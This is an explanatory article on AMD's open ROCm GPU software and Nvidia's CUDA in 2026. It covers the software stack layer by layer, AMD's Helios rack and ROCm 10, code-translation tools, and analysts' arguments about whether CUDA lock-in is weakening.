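# AMD's open ROCm software and Nvidia's CUDA lead in 2026

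## What ROCm and CUDA do, and what AMD announced in July 2026

ROCm and CUDA are software platforms for programming graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Each consists of compilers, libraries, drivers and tools. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, owns CUDA, keeps most of it proprietary and supports it only on Nvidia GPUs. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, develops ROCm for AMD chips and publishes most of the code.

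CUDA is older and far more widely used than ROCm, and much of the world's AI code was written for it. Moving that code to other chips and retraining the people who wrote it is costly and risky, a problem usually called CUDA lock-in. On 23 July 2026, at its Advancing AI event in San Francisco, AMD presented a new GPU, a rack that joins 72 of them, and new software. Analysts disagreed about whether open code, portable frameworks and AI-written software could now reduce buyers' dependence on CUDA. This is hard to judge partly because a buyer can depend heavily on CUDA at one level of the software and hardly at all at another.

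### One multiplication, from the model to the chip

An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error, working out how much each weight contributed to it and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference uses the finished weights to answer a request, without changing them. In a language model, inference starts with prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once, followed by decode, which produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

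Both training and inference consist largely of matrix multiplications. In prefill, for example, a model computes Y = XW, where X has a row for each token of the prompt and W holds weights. If the prompt has 4,096 tokens and W measures 8,192 by 8,192, each entry of Y is a sum of 8,192 products, and the multiplication takes about 2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 8,192 operations, or 550 billion. A large model performs hundreds of such multiplications to process one prompt.

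A researcher writes this step in a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX, as a line of Python that doesn't specify a chip. PyTorch checks which device holds the matrices and calls that vendor's library. The AMD build of PyTorch uses Nvidia's names, so a script that requests a "cuda" device gets an AMD GPU. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) show that the file-transfer functions AMD enabled in November 2026 also use an Nvidia name, torch.cuda.gds. The shared names let many existing scripts run without edits.

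For inference, most operators run a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang on top of the framework. The engine merges requests from many users into one batch, so the rows of X may come from dozens of conversations, and it stores results from earlier tokens for reuse. Both engines are open source and run on both vendors' chips. Nvidia also offers its own engine, TensorRT-LLM. AMD focuses on the shared engines. According to its release post *ROCm 10.0*, it now supplies ready-made vLLM containers so that users don't have to build the engine themselves.

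The framework then passes the multiplication to a math library, which is cuBLAS or cuBLASLt on Nvidia and rocBLAS or hipBLASLt on AMD. The library contains many small GPU programs, called kernels, for the same operation. Each kernel suits certain matrix sizes and number formats, and the library selects one for the job. The hipBLASLt kernel catalogue for AMD's MI300 series alone took up about 3.8 GB of disk space until AMD began compressing it to about 194 MB. Choosing a poorly suited kernel wastes much of the chip's capacity, so ROCm 10.0 added a tool that lets teams tune the selection for their own workloads on their own machines.

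The two phases of inference, prefill and decode, need different kernels. AMD rates its new GPU, the MI455X, at 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and its memory at 23.3 terabytes a second. At those peak rates, the 550 billion operations in the example would take about 27 microseconds, and reading W from memory (67 MB, at one byte per weight) would take about 3 microseconds. In decode with a single user, X shrinks to one row. The arithmetic then takes less than a hundredth of a microsecond, but the GPU must still read all of W, so memory speed is the limit. A good decode kernel therefore reads weights as fast as the memory allows, while a good prefill kernel keeps the arithmetic units busy.

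A matrix kernel cuts Y into tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads. The group loads the matching strips of X and W into a small, fast memory on the chip, multiplies them in dedicated matrix circuits and adds up the products. The size of the tiles and the order of the loads strongly affect how close the kernel comes to the chip's peak speed. Nvidia's programmers write kernels in CUDA C++, often with a template library called CUTLASS. AMD's equivalents are the language HIP and the library Composable Kernel. HIP follows CUDA closely, down to the function names (cudaMalloc becomes hipMalloc), and an AMD tool called HIPIFY automates much of the renaming. Programmers can also write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language released by OpenAI, and compile them for either vendor's chips.

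When W is too large for one GPU, the software splits it across several, each GPU computes part of the result, and a communication library combines the parts. Nvidia's library is NCCL and AMD's is RCCL. Nvidia publishes NCCL's source code, and AMD built RCCL from it. AMD still merges in Nvidia's newer versions, and in ROCm 10.0 it moved from NCCL 2.28.3 to 2.30.4.

The compiler turns a kernel into instructions that the chip can execute. Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, first produces PTX, an intermediate instruction set that Nvidia keeps stable across chip generations, and then SASS, the machine code for a particular chip. The driver can translate the PTX again for a newer GPU, so old programs keep running. But the fastest kernels use instructions that exist on only one generation, and Nvidia still has to rewrite those. AMD's compiler, which builds on the open-source LLVM project, normally goes straight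 to machine code for one chip family: gfx942 for the MI300 series, gfx950 for the MI350 series and gfx1250, a new instruction set, for the MI455X. Machine code for one of these does not run on another, so AMD must rebuild its libraries for each. AMD has begun to add its own intermediate layer using the open standard SPIR-V, which its rocBLAS library supports as of the version described in AMD's *ROCm 7.14*.

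The runtime and the driver come last. They reserve memory on the GPU, put the compiled kernel in a queue and start it. On AMD hardware, these are the HIP runtime, a lower-level runtime called ROCr, and the Linux driver amdgpu. Beneath them is firmware, which AMD supplies but server makers distribute. AMD warns in its *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026) that the firmware, driver and ROCm versions have to match.

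| Layer | On Nvidia GPUs | On AMD GPUs | What a switch from Nvidia to AMD involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | Installing the AMD build and testing again |
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM, SGLang | New settings and tuning; a new engine for users of TensorRT-LLM |
| Libraries | cuBLAS, cuBLASLt, NCCL | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, RCCL | Replacing library calls and finding substitutes for missing functions |
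| Kernels | CUDA C++, CUTLASS | HIP, Composable Kernel | Translating the code, then tuning it again for speed |
| Compiler | nvcc | HIP compiler, built on LLVM | Changing build scripts and compiler-specific code |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime and driver | HIP, ROCr, amdgpu | New system images, monitoring and operating routines |
| Instruction set | PTX, SASS | gfx942, gfx950, gfx1250 | Rewriting anything in PTX or assembly |

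A company that serves a popular open model through vLLM may own almost no CUDA code, and its lock-in consists of testing, tuning and its engineers' habits. A laboratory that has spent years writing its own kernels, some of them containing PTX, has far more to redo. AMD gives one figure for the work involved. It says users of its robotics products keep on average 75 percent of their CUDA code when they move to ROCm (Millward, 2026, *AMD Advancing AI 2026*). But the share of code kept is a weak measure of effort, because the other quarter may contain the kernels that took longest to write, and the code they keep may run slowly until someone tunes it.

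### From CUDA's launch to ROCm 10

Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released version 1.0 the following year. Before that, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for general arithmetic had to express the problem as graphics. CUDA let programmers write in a version of C, and it ran on ordinary gaming cards, so students could learn it cheaply. When neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, researchers were training them on Nvidia GPUs with CUDA code. In 2014, Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made kernels for neural networks.

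AMD shipped ROCm 1.0 in April 2016, about nine years after the first full CUDA release. It consisted of a C++ compiler and HIP, and AMD aimed it at high-performance computing, such as scientific work on supercomputers. AI became the main business later. AMD released ROCm 7 on 16 September 2025 (AMD, *ROCm 7.0.0 release notes*, 2025), adding support for the MI350X and MI355X, the generation before the MI455X.

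AMD then moved ROCm to a new automated build system, TheRock, which compiles, tests and packages the whole platform in public code repositories. After preview versions 7.9 to 7.13, AMD published ROCm 7.14, the first production release from TheRock, in July 2026. This version also filled some gaps in ROCm's libraries. For example, AMD changed hipBLASLt to match a behaviour of Nvidia's cuBLASLt and added a sparse-matrix format that Nvidia's cuSPARSE already supported.

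ROCm 10 followed on 27 August 2026. AMD skipped versions 8 and 9 to mark ten years of the platform. One source tree now covers AMD's data-center GPUs, its graphics cards and the graphics built into its laptop chips, on both Linux and Windows. This gives AMD something close to the cheap entry point that gaming cards gave CUDA. AMD's largest single investment in the release went into communication between GPUs, the part of the software that a 72-GPU rack depends on most. AMD said it aimed to close gaps with NCCL and with NVSHMEM, the Nvidia library through which GPUs exchange data directly. It claims only that its counterpart to NVSHMEM has come "closer to functional parity".

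AMD promises a new ROCm version about every six weeks and has kept to that schedule. Version 10.1.0 came out on 5 October and 10.2.0, the latest as of early December, on 18 November. The pace gets newer frameworks to users quickly. Between those two versions, AMD moved its supported vLLM from 0.29.0 to 0.32.0 and PyTorch from 2.14.0 to 2.15.0. Frequent releases also bring breaking changes. Version 10.2.0 changed the meaning of one profiler option and the exit codes of the GPU management tool, so operators must revise scripts that rely on either.

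### What AMD presented on 23 July

According to AMD's keynote slides, each MI455X has 432 GB of memory and a peak speed of 40 quadrillion operations a second (40 petaflops) in FP4, a 4-bit number format that many operators compress their models to use. Its peak in 8-bit FP8 is half that. In AMD's measurements, the chip reached 20 petaflops in FP4, half its peak, and 20 of its 23.3 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth in a decode test. Chips always run below their peak rates in practice, but the slides don't show how much of the gap in arithmetic speed better kernels could close and how much is due to power limits or other hardware constraints.

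Helios joins 72 of these GPUs with 18 of AMD's new Venice server processors in one rack. The memory adds up to about 31 TB, and the links among the GPUs carry 260 terabytes a second in total, so that software can treat the rack as one very large machine. AMD measured Helios against Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's own 72-GPU rack:

| | Helios | AMD's comparison with Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 compute, peak | 2.9 exaflops | +15% |
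| FP8 compute, peak | 1.4 exaflops | +15% |
| Memory capacity | 31 TB | +50% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 PB/s | +6% |
| Bandwidth between GPUs in the rack | 260 TB/s | the same |
| Bandwidth to other racks | 43 TB/s | +50% |

AMD's clearest advantage is memory, which matters for inference because a rack with more memory can hold larger models or serve more users at once. The gain in useful output is smaller. AMD said Helios produces 10 to 15 percent more tokens per second per GPU than Vera Rubin, and up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar. These are AMD's own figures, and a badly tuned kernel or a slow communication library could erase a lead of 10 or 15 percent.

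AMD also announced that it would combine Helios with wafer-sized chips from Cerebras, another AI-chip company, for customers who want very fast answers. The combined system uses disaggregated inference, which runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. The first systems were due in Cerebras's own cloud in the second half of 2026. AMD also showed the MI430X for scientific computing and government buyers. It has hardware for high-precision arithmetic and the same 432 GB of memory, and was due in the first half of 2027.

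AMD introduced ROCm.AI, a set of tools that AI coding agents use to install, run and tune workloads on AMD chips. The company presented it as the third part of its software strategy, after open source and what it calls abstraction, which means that developers write in Python or a framework and rarely use the chip's own language. All three are meant to reduce the advantage Nvidia gets from existing hand-written CUDA code and the people who know how to write it.

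### Shipments and first racks

AMD had large buyers before the keynote. Microsoft planned to deploy Helios "at scale" on its Azure cloud for internal use and for customers, though the size of the purchase was unclear, according to Kampman (2026) in *Microsoft will deploy AMD's Helios rack-scale AI accelerator 'at scale' on Azure*. On 22 July AMD announced an agreement to sell the AI company Anthropic up to two gigawatts of its Instinct MI450 chips from the first half of 2027. The deal includes an AMD investment in Anthropic. At the keynote, OpenAI's Sachin Katti said his company would start deploying Helios "at massive scale" towards the end of 2026 and accelerate through 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also said at the keynote that Helios was in full production and that shipments would start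 at the end of the third quarter.

Su told financial analysts on 3 November that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She said customers were running their latest models on the racks with "very strong performance". She expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others began shipping systems.

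Su did not say how many racks AMD had shipped. If shipments started as late in the quarter as she had forecast in July, the oldest customer racks had been running for little more than a month when she spoke. That is long enough to show that the software works for some of the most skilled engineering teams in the industry, but too short to show much about reliability. AMD's record data-center revenue of $8.5 billion for the quarter doesn't reveal the number of racks either, because it includes a fast-growing business in server processors. The deployments planned for 2027 will be a bigger test. An analyst on the call put them at roughly three gigawatts of AMD systems, and Su replied that AMD already knew which data centers its GPUs were going to.

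On 16 November, Peddie (2026) reported in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that AMD had added a second GPU for the rack, the MI450X, which has less memory than the MI455X but keeps Helios's throughput. Buyers who want 432 GB per GPU will now have to check which of the two chips a Helios rack contains.

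## The view that open software will loosen CUDA's hold

The argument that CUDA lock-in will weaken rests on three claims. AMD publishes most of ROCm's code, so customers and outside programmers can fix and tune it, down to individual chip instructions. Most people who build AI systems now work in PyTorch or Triton and seldom write CUDA. AI coding agents can rewrite the CUDA code that remains. If all three are true, switching to AMD will take less rework each year.

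At the July keynote, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Lisa Su named open platforms as one of AMD's three priorities and called the combined work of many companies a "force multiplier". She defended open AI models on similar grounds that day, saying they give people "a level of transparency and control" (Herrera, 2026, *AMD’s Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach*). Vamsi Boppana, AMD's senior vice president of AI, told the keynote audience that open source gives AMD "velocity and scale" and that abstraction makes developers more productive. Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president of AI software, said in Computer Weekly's *AMD pushes for open ecosystem to challenge Cuda dominance* that AMD could try closed source, "but we won't get the velocity of an open ecosystem". AMD has fewer engineers than Nvidia and started years later, so it has good reason to want outside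 help.

Two people outside AMD made much the same case in July. Philippe Tillet of OpenAI, who created Triton, credited AMD's open compiler with large speed gains. Bob O'Donnell, president of the research firm TECHnalysis, said the event "makes them a serious, real competitor, finally", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AMD moves beyond challenger status in the race for AI platform leadership* (2026). He was describing AMD as a whole, including its racks and server processors. On software, he said only that AI translation and Triton were "starting to make that moat become less of a factor".

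Neither Tillet nor O'Donnell spoke in a neutral setting. TechNewsWorld's *Assessing AMD's 2025 Momentum and Its CES 2026 Reveals* reports that AMD has given OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares, that depends on how much AMD hardware OpenAI deploys. O'Donnell spoke on a video channel that was a paid media partner of the event, though SiliconANGLE says AMD had no editorial control. Tillet's evidence is still useful because his team has programmed both vendors' chips at the lowest levels.

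### What outsiders can do with open code

Suppose a kernel on an AMD MI355X runs at half the expected speed because the compiler placed a memory load too late, leaving the arithmetic units waiting for data. An engineer who finds this in the machine code can rewrite the kernel. She can also change how the compiler orders instructions, rebuild it, test the result and send the change to AMD. On an Nvidia GPU she could rewrite the CUDA C++ or the PTX, but Nvidia's closed assembler sets the final instruction order.

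Tillet said open access to AMD's whole compiler had let OpenAI's coding agents become good at very low-level work, including scheduling assembly instructions. He doubted that OpenAI could have achieved the same gains "in a fully closed source stack", though he gave no figures.

Elangovan goes further in the podcast interview *All software is an optimization of tokens and time*. He argues that AI models have already learned about ROCm and AMD's hardware because the code is public, and that agents can now work on any layer of it. His argument is strongest for the compiler and the runtime, where Nvidia keeps much of its code private. It is weaker for ordinary kernels, because AI models also have plenty of Nvidia examples to learn from. Programmers have published far more CUDA code than HIP code, and Nvidia itself publishes CUTLASS and NCCL.

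Elangovan also calls ROCm "fully open source", which is slightly too strong. AMD's *ROCm license* (2026) explains that each component is licensed separately and that the permissive MIT licence on the main ROCm repository covers mostly documentation. The HIP runtime, the compiler, the math libraries and RCCL are open. AMD keeps its proprietary packages in a separate directory and supplies two items, a set of compiler optimizations for its server processors and the ROCprof Trace Decoder, only as binaries. The decoder converts a GPU's raw record of executed instructions into something a profiler can display, so engineers who tune at the instruction level may rely on a tool they can't repair. The firmware on the GPUs is also binary-only.

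An outsider who fixes a bug in a ROCm library submits the change on GitHub, where AMD's engineers review it. AMD's build system, TheRock, then tests it with the rest of the platform. AMD publishes nightly builds, release candidates and stable versions, so users can install the fix soon after AMD merges it or wait for the next stable version.

The maintainers of PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang decide which fixes to merge into their projects, and a merged fix reaches users with the project's next release, whatever AMD's schedule. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives an example from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that says it reports more ROCm bugs than anyone else. When the MiniMax M3 model came out, SemiAnalysis's team of about two and a half engineers used coding agents to find and fix faults in the serving engines. One change to vLLM let AMD GPUs use speculative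 decoding with the model, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. Another made a compact number format work on the older MI300X and MI325X. The team says it could not have worked this fast three to six months earlier.

Some of the open code that AMD relies on belongs to Nvidia. NIXL is Nvidia's library for moving the KV cache, the stored results from earlier tokens, from one GPU to another. AMD had been maintaining its own copy, which took engineering time. On 15 May 2026, an AMD engineer proposed adding AMD support to NIXL itself, behind a switch that is off by default. The change was merged on 4 June, after Nvidia had reviewed it and AMD had shown that it left the CUDA version untouched. In July, however, the project still had no automatic tests on AMD GPUs, according to Shan and colleagues, so a later change could break AMD support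 without anyone noticing right away. But Nvidia said in 2025 that it would not help AMD adapt its RCCL library to a large rewrite of Nvidia's NCCL.

### Translating CUDA code with HIP

A company that owns CUDA source code can translate it into HIP. Take a kernel that multiplies every number in an array by a constant:

```
__global__ void scale(float *x, float a, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
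    if (i < n) x[i] = a * x[i];
}
```

Each thread works out its own position, i, and handles one number. AMD's HIP compiler accepts this kernel without any changes. The differences are in the surrounding program, which reserves GPU memory, copies the numbers in, starts the kernel and waits for it to finish:

| CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|
| `cudaMalloc(&d, bytes);` | `hipMalloc(&d, bytes);` |
| `cudaMemcpy(d, h, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);` | `hipMemcpy(d, h, bytes, hipMemcpyHostToDevice);` |
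| `scale<<<blocks, 256>>>(d, 2.0f, n);` | `scale<<<blocks, 256>>>(d, 2.0f, n);` |
| `cudaDeviceSynchronize();` | `hipDeviceSynchronize();` |

HIPIFY makes these replacements automatically. One version searches the text for CUDA names and swaps them. Another parses the program as a compiler would, so it handles complicated code better. Neither can translate PTX embedded in a kernel, so programmers have to rewrite those parts by hand.

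The translated `scale` kernel will probably run well, because it does almost nothing except read and write memory. A translated matrix kernel is less likely to, because its programmer chose the number of threads, the tile sizes and the order of the loads to suit an Nvidia chip, and HIPIFY keeps those choices.

Nvidia GPUs, for example, execute threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-center GPUs up to the MI355X use groups of 64. *AMD GPU Support in Triton Gluon Framework* describes this and other differences. If a CUDA programmer launches a kernel in blocks of 32 threads, each block fills a whole group on Nvidia but only half a group on an MI300X. The AMD chip takes as long to run a half-filled group as a full one, so the kernel gives correct answers but may be up to twice as slow as it should be.

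Tile sizes also make it harder to move kernels from Nvidia to AMD chips. A kernel that computes a square tile of the result, T numbers on each side, does T operations for every number it loads. Larger tiles therefore need fewer loads for the same work, but they take up more of the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100 has 228 KB of this memory per processing unit, while AMD's MI300X has 64 KB. A kernel that fills the H100's fast memory won't start on an MI300X until someone shrinks its tiles, and a tile half as wide does half as much work per load. The programmer then has to look for another arrangement that suits the AMD chip.

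Applications also depend on Nvidia's libraries. After AMD's 2025 event, the market research firm TBR observed in *AMD Lays Out its Road Map to Erode NVIDIA’s Dominance* that some complex CUDA applications ran more slowly after translation because AMD had not yet reproduced Nvidia's optimizations.

CUDA kernels written for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, should need less restructuring on the MI455X than on older AMD chips, although the matrix instructions still differ. The MI455X executes threads in groups of 32, has 320 KB of fast memory per processing unit, and includes a data-moving circuit that Shan and colleagues call almost identical to one in Nvidia's GPUs. They think AMD took much of the design from Hopper. AMD's own older kernels fit the new chip less well.

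AI agents could take over much of the work that HIPIFY leaves undone. An agent can change a tile size, measure the result and try again, whereas HIPIFY only changes names. This is why O'Donnell considered ROCm.AI so important. Boppana made the strongest claim, predicting that AI would "remove any remaining barriers to broad adoption". Sarbjeet Johal, an analyst on O'Donnell's panel, doubted that anyone could match 18 years of Nvidia libraries so quickly.

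### Writing once in PyTorch or Triton

Developers who never write CUDA have no CUDA code to translate for AMD's chips. Boppana said AMD was becoming part of the default setup in PyTorch, JAX, vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Anyone who trains or serves a standard model can work entirely with such tools, though he gave no figure for how many developers now do.

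Below the framework, Triton offers something similar for kernels. Tillet began it in 2018 out of frustration with tuning matrix multiplications in CUDA, according to NVIDIA's *Philippe Tillet*. The `scale` kernel looks like this in Triton:

```
@triton.jit
def scale(x, a, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    v = tl.load(x + i, mask=i < n)
    tl.store(x + i, a * v, mask=i < n)
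```

In Triton, the programmer describes what happens to a block of numbers, say 1,024 of them, without mentioning threads. Triton first turns the function into an intermediate form that is much the same for both vendors, then divides the block among threads. By default it uses four thread groups, which means 128 threads handling eight numbers each on an Nvidia GPU and 256 threads handling four each on AMD's MI355X. If the kernel multiplies matrices, Triton also picks the matrix instruction at this stage.

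LLVM then finishes the compilation, producing PTX for Nvidia's chips and machine code for AMD's. The programmer keeps one source file, and the problem of half-filled thread groups does not arise.

Many people use Triton without knowing it, because PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, takes a model written in ordinary Python, merges neighbouring operations and generates Triton kernels for them. A researcher can get custom kernels on both AMD and Nvidia chips without writing any.

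Triton code may not run as fast when it is moved to a different chip. A block size of 1,024 may be a good choice on one chip and a poor one on another, so Triton lets programmers list several settings and keeps whichever runs fastest on the machine being used. If the author tested only on Nvidia hardware, the list may not include a setting that suits AMD. Nvidia also works on Triton for its own GPUs. The language makes it easier to leave Nvidia without making Nvidia's chips less attractive.

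### ZLUDA and SCALE

Some developers have tried to run CUDA software on AMD chips without rewriting it. ZLUDA, an open-source project by Andrzej Janik, works with compiled programs. It replaces Nvidia's driver library, intercepts the program's calls and translates its PTX code for the AMD GPU while the program runs. AMD funded the work for about two years and then stopped. In 2024 it asked Janik to withdraw code he had published, and he began rebuilding ZLUDA with funding from another backer, now mainly for AI programs. In 2025 the project had two full-time developers.

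SCALE, a proprietary compiler that the British company Spectral Compute released in 2024, requires a program's source code. It replaces Nvidia's compiler and turns CUDA C++, including embedded PTX, directly into AMD machine code, so developers don't have to maintain a separate HIP version.

Nvidia's CUDA licence forbids users from decompiling CUDA's output to translate it for other companies' chips. This is a bigger legal worry for ZLUDA than for SCALE, which never handles Nvidia's compiled output. Both projects start from kernels tuned for Nvidia, so they face the same speed problems as HIPIFY. They are most useful for programs that a company can't or won't change and that don't need the chip's full speed. AMD's 2026 software strategy doesn't depend on either project.

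### The work beneath the abstraction

The main objection to the openness argument is that AMD and Nvidia each still need kernels, libraries and tuning for their own chips. A model can move to AMD without source code changes and still cost more to run there because one important kernel is slow. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* (2026) makes this objection while agreeing that PyTorch and Triton make applications more portable and that open code lets outsiders help AMD close gaps.

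Tillet's own experience supports this. He told the keynote audience that Triton had not given OpenAI enough control when it needed the highest performance, so his team developed a lower-level language called Gluon. According to AMD, OpenAI uses Triton mainly for research, where quick changes matter, and Gluon for performance-sensitive work such as inference. Gluon works on both vendors' chips, but the programmer must decide how to spread data across threads and specify the group size, 32 or 64. A finely tuned Gluon kernel is therefore much less portable than a Triton one, so even OpenAI, which has perhaps the best Triton programmers in the world, gives up some portability where speed matters most.

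AMD's new Python-based kernel language, FlyDSL, and its serving engine, ATOM, are open source, but AMD built them for its own hardware. Code that depends on them is harder to move to other hardware, and improvements to ATOM don't automatically help people who use vLLM. Shan and colleagues want AMD to put its best kernels into shared engines such as vLLM instead of building "an AMD-only island".

People who expect lock-in to weaken can fairly reply to TBR that Nvidia's chips also need hardware-specific work, and that buyers care about who has to do it. When companies all wrote their own CUDA kernels, each had to rewrite them before it could leave Nvidia. Now AMD, the maintainers of vLLM and a few large laboratories can write a fast kernel once, and thousands of users get it with their next update. Most of the work of switching then falls to AMD, except for laboratories with their own kernels.

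Open software can loosen CUDA's hold only if improvements to ROCm become public and AMD turns them into dependable software. Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research, writing in SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Lisa Su’s keynote at AMD Advancing AI* (2026), called openness AMD's best strategic tool, though "necessary but not sufficient". OpenAI's Sachin Katti said at the keynote that his company believed it could share the methods it was developing for AMD chips, for use with everyone's models, but permissive licences like MIT don't require it to. OpenAI and Anthropic can modify ROCm's permissively licensed libraries for their own racks and keep their fastest kernels private, which would leave smaller buyers with whatever AMD has produced itself. TBR says that one of the things AMD must do in the 12 to 18 months after the event is move customers' optimizations into standard ROCm releases.

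## The view that CUDA's lead will last

Sarbjeet Johal of Stackpane argued at AMD's event, on a panel broadcast by SiliconANGLE, that CUDA's lead would hold. He said no rival could make up 18 years in a year or two, because "developers live by the libraries". Five days earlier, in SiliconANGLE's *AMD's next reinvention* (2026), analysts at theCUBE Research had called CUDA one of the strongest software moats in technology. They said ROCm was improving rapidly but still trailed in maturity and number of developers.

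If anything, Johal's figure is low, because Nvidia celebrated CUDA's 20th anniversary in 2026 and ROCm is ten years old. The years matter because much of what Nvidia and its customers built in that time lies outside the PyTorch code that moves easily to another chip.

### Huang's argument from the installed base

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until the company announced his resignation in November 2026, based his argument on the number of machines that run CUDA. In his March keynote, published as Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), he said hundreds of millions of GPUs and computing systems now do. He argued that developers choose CUDA because their software will then run almost anywhere. Some of them invent an algorithm that opens a new market, as happened with deep learning. Companies entering that market buy Nvidia GPUs, which gives the next developer even more machines to write for.

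Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks a large installed base matters more than good design. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*) that x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, drew more criticism than any other but outlasted more elegant designs. "Install base defines an architecture," he said. CUDA also had early competitors, including the open standard OpenCL.

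Nvidia spent heavily to build CUDA's installed base. It put CUDA on every GeForce gaming card, whether or not the customer would use it, and its staff taught university classes and wrote books. By Huang's account, CUDA raised the cost of a card by 50 percent when the company's gross margin was 35 percent. At those rates, the cost of making a card that sold for $100 would rise from $65 to $97.50. Gamers wouldn't pay more for a feature they didn't need, so almost all the profit disappeared, and the investment took about a decade to pay off.

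Not all of those GPUs matter to a buyer of AI racks. A student's gaming card helps produce a future CUDA programmer and gives a small software company something to test on, but it has little bearing on whether a cloud company can serve a large model on Helios. Huang also said that rental prices were rising for Ampere GPUs, which Nvidia first shipped about six years ago, and he credited the range of CUDA software that keeps old chips useful. But in April he told another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, that GPUs were in short supply, which would raise the price of old chips whatever software they ran.

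Huang directed parts of his case at Google's TPU, a more specialised chip, and they work less well against AMD. He argued that AI advances through new algorithms, such as new attention mechanisms or combinations of two model types, and that researchers need a freely programmable chip to invent them. AMD's GPUs are also freely programmable, using a language that closely follows CUDA. Against AMD, Nvidia has to rely on the software and skills that people have developed around its chips.

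### What a buyer who leaves has to replace

Nvidia offers libraries for many fields besides AI. cuDF speeds up work on large tables of data, cuVS searches documents and images by meaning, and cuLitho does calculations for printing circuits on silicon. Huang said that if Nvidia had not created cuLitho, nobody would have. IBM is building cuDF into its database product watsonx.data, and Nvidia's keynote gave the food company Nestlé as an example of a user, which ran the same job five times faster at 83 percent lower cost. Nestlé had been using ordinary processors, so the comparison shows the value of moving to GPUs rather than an advantage over AMD's GPUs.

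To switch to AMD, a company that uses cuDF in its data pipeline needs a library with the same functions and similar speed, and it has to check that the results match. Installing a different build of PyTorch isn't enough. cuDF's code is public, and AMD has published a port called hipDF that the company could start with. Specialised libraries with closed code and few users are harder to replace, because AMD would have to write its own version for a small market.

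AMD's documentation shows a gap in a library that matters more to buyers of AI racks. Many large models are now mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. When the sub-networks are spread over many GPUs, the software must send each token to the GPUs that hold the chosen ones, collect the results, and repeat this in layer after layer. With an ordinary communication library, the program typically finishes a computing kernel, runs a separate step to move the data, and then starts the next kernel. Nvidia's NVSHMEM lets a running kernel write directly into another GPU's memory, so it can send the first results while still computing the rest.

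By ROCm 10, AMD's rocSHMEM, the counterpart to Nvidia's NVSHMEM, had narrowed the gap, but some functions were still missing or incomplete. An engineer whose kernel uses one of those functions has to redesign how the kernel communicates, and automatically renaming CUDA calls won't help.

Kernels that exist on both platforms can still differ in quality. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that the number of Nvidia engineers working with AI labs was "insane" and that they often doubled the speed of a lab's software. He compared GPUs to Formula 1 cars, which many people could drive at a hundred miles an hour but few could push to the limit. Huang has an obvious interest in saying this and gave no measurements. Still, tuning that doubled speed would easily outweigh AMD's hardware lead, and a much smaller gain could too. If kernels reached 60 percent of peak speed on Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack and 50 percent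 on AMD's Helios, Helios would deliver 57.5 units of work for every 60 on the Nvidia rack, despite its 15 percent higher peak.

Tuning also depends on diagnostic tools. Nvidia's Nsight Systems shows when each part of a program ran, and Nsight Compute examines a single kernel in detail. AMD has its own profilers, but engineers who switch must learn them and rebuild their Nsight scripts and habits. Engineers also need a platform they can trust, because when a training run suddenly starts producing nonsense, the fault could lie in the model, the framework, a kernel, the communication library, the driver or the chip. Huang put the engineer's question as "was it you or was it the computer?" He admitted that Nvidia still has plenty of bugs, but argued that CUDA has been used so much that the fault is more likely to be in the customer's own code. On a less tested platform, engineers have to check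 more of these layers each time, which takes up the time of a company's most expensive staff.

Developers are also easier to find for CUDA than for ROCm. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026) quotes Forbes as counting more than 4 million CUDA developers and more than 3,000 optimised applications. The developer count probably includes many people who call a CUDA library but have never written a kernel. A company hiring for ROCm can recruit from the same group, since ROCm's programming interface, HIP, closely resembles CUDA, but it will have to pay new employees for the months they spend learning how AMD's chips behave.

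Customers usually don't have the source code for software they buy, so they can't adapt it to AMD GPUs themselves. A company that makes engineering or medical software tests and certifies each version on particular combinations of chips and drivers, and may refuse to support any others. If the vendor has certified only Nvidia GPUs, the customer can't solve this with HIP, Triton or an AI agent. It has to wait for the vendor, which will consider how many customers own AMD hardware. IDC (2026), a market research firm, said after the July event that winning these certifications might be as important to AMD as faster processors. It also expected customers to change platforms only for a clear gain in performance, cost or business results.

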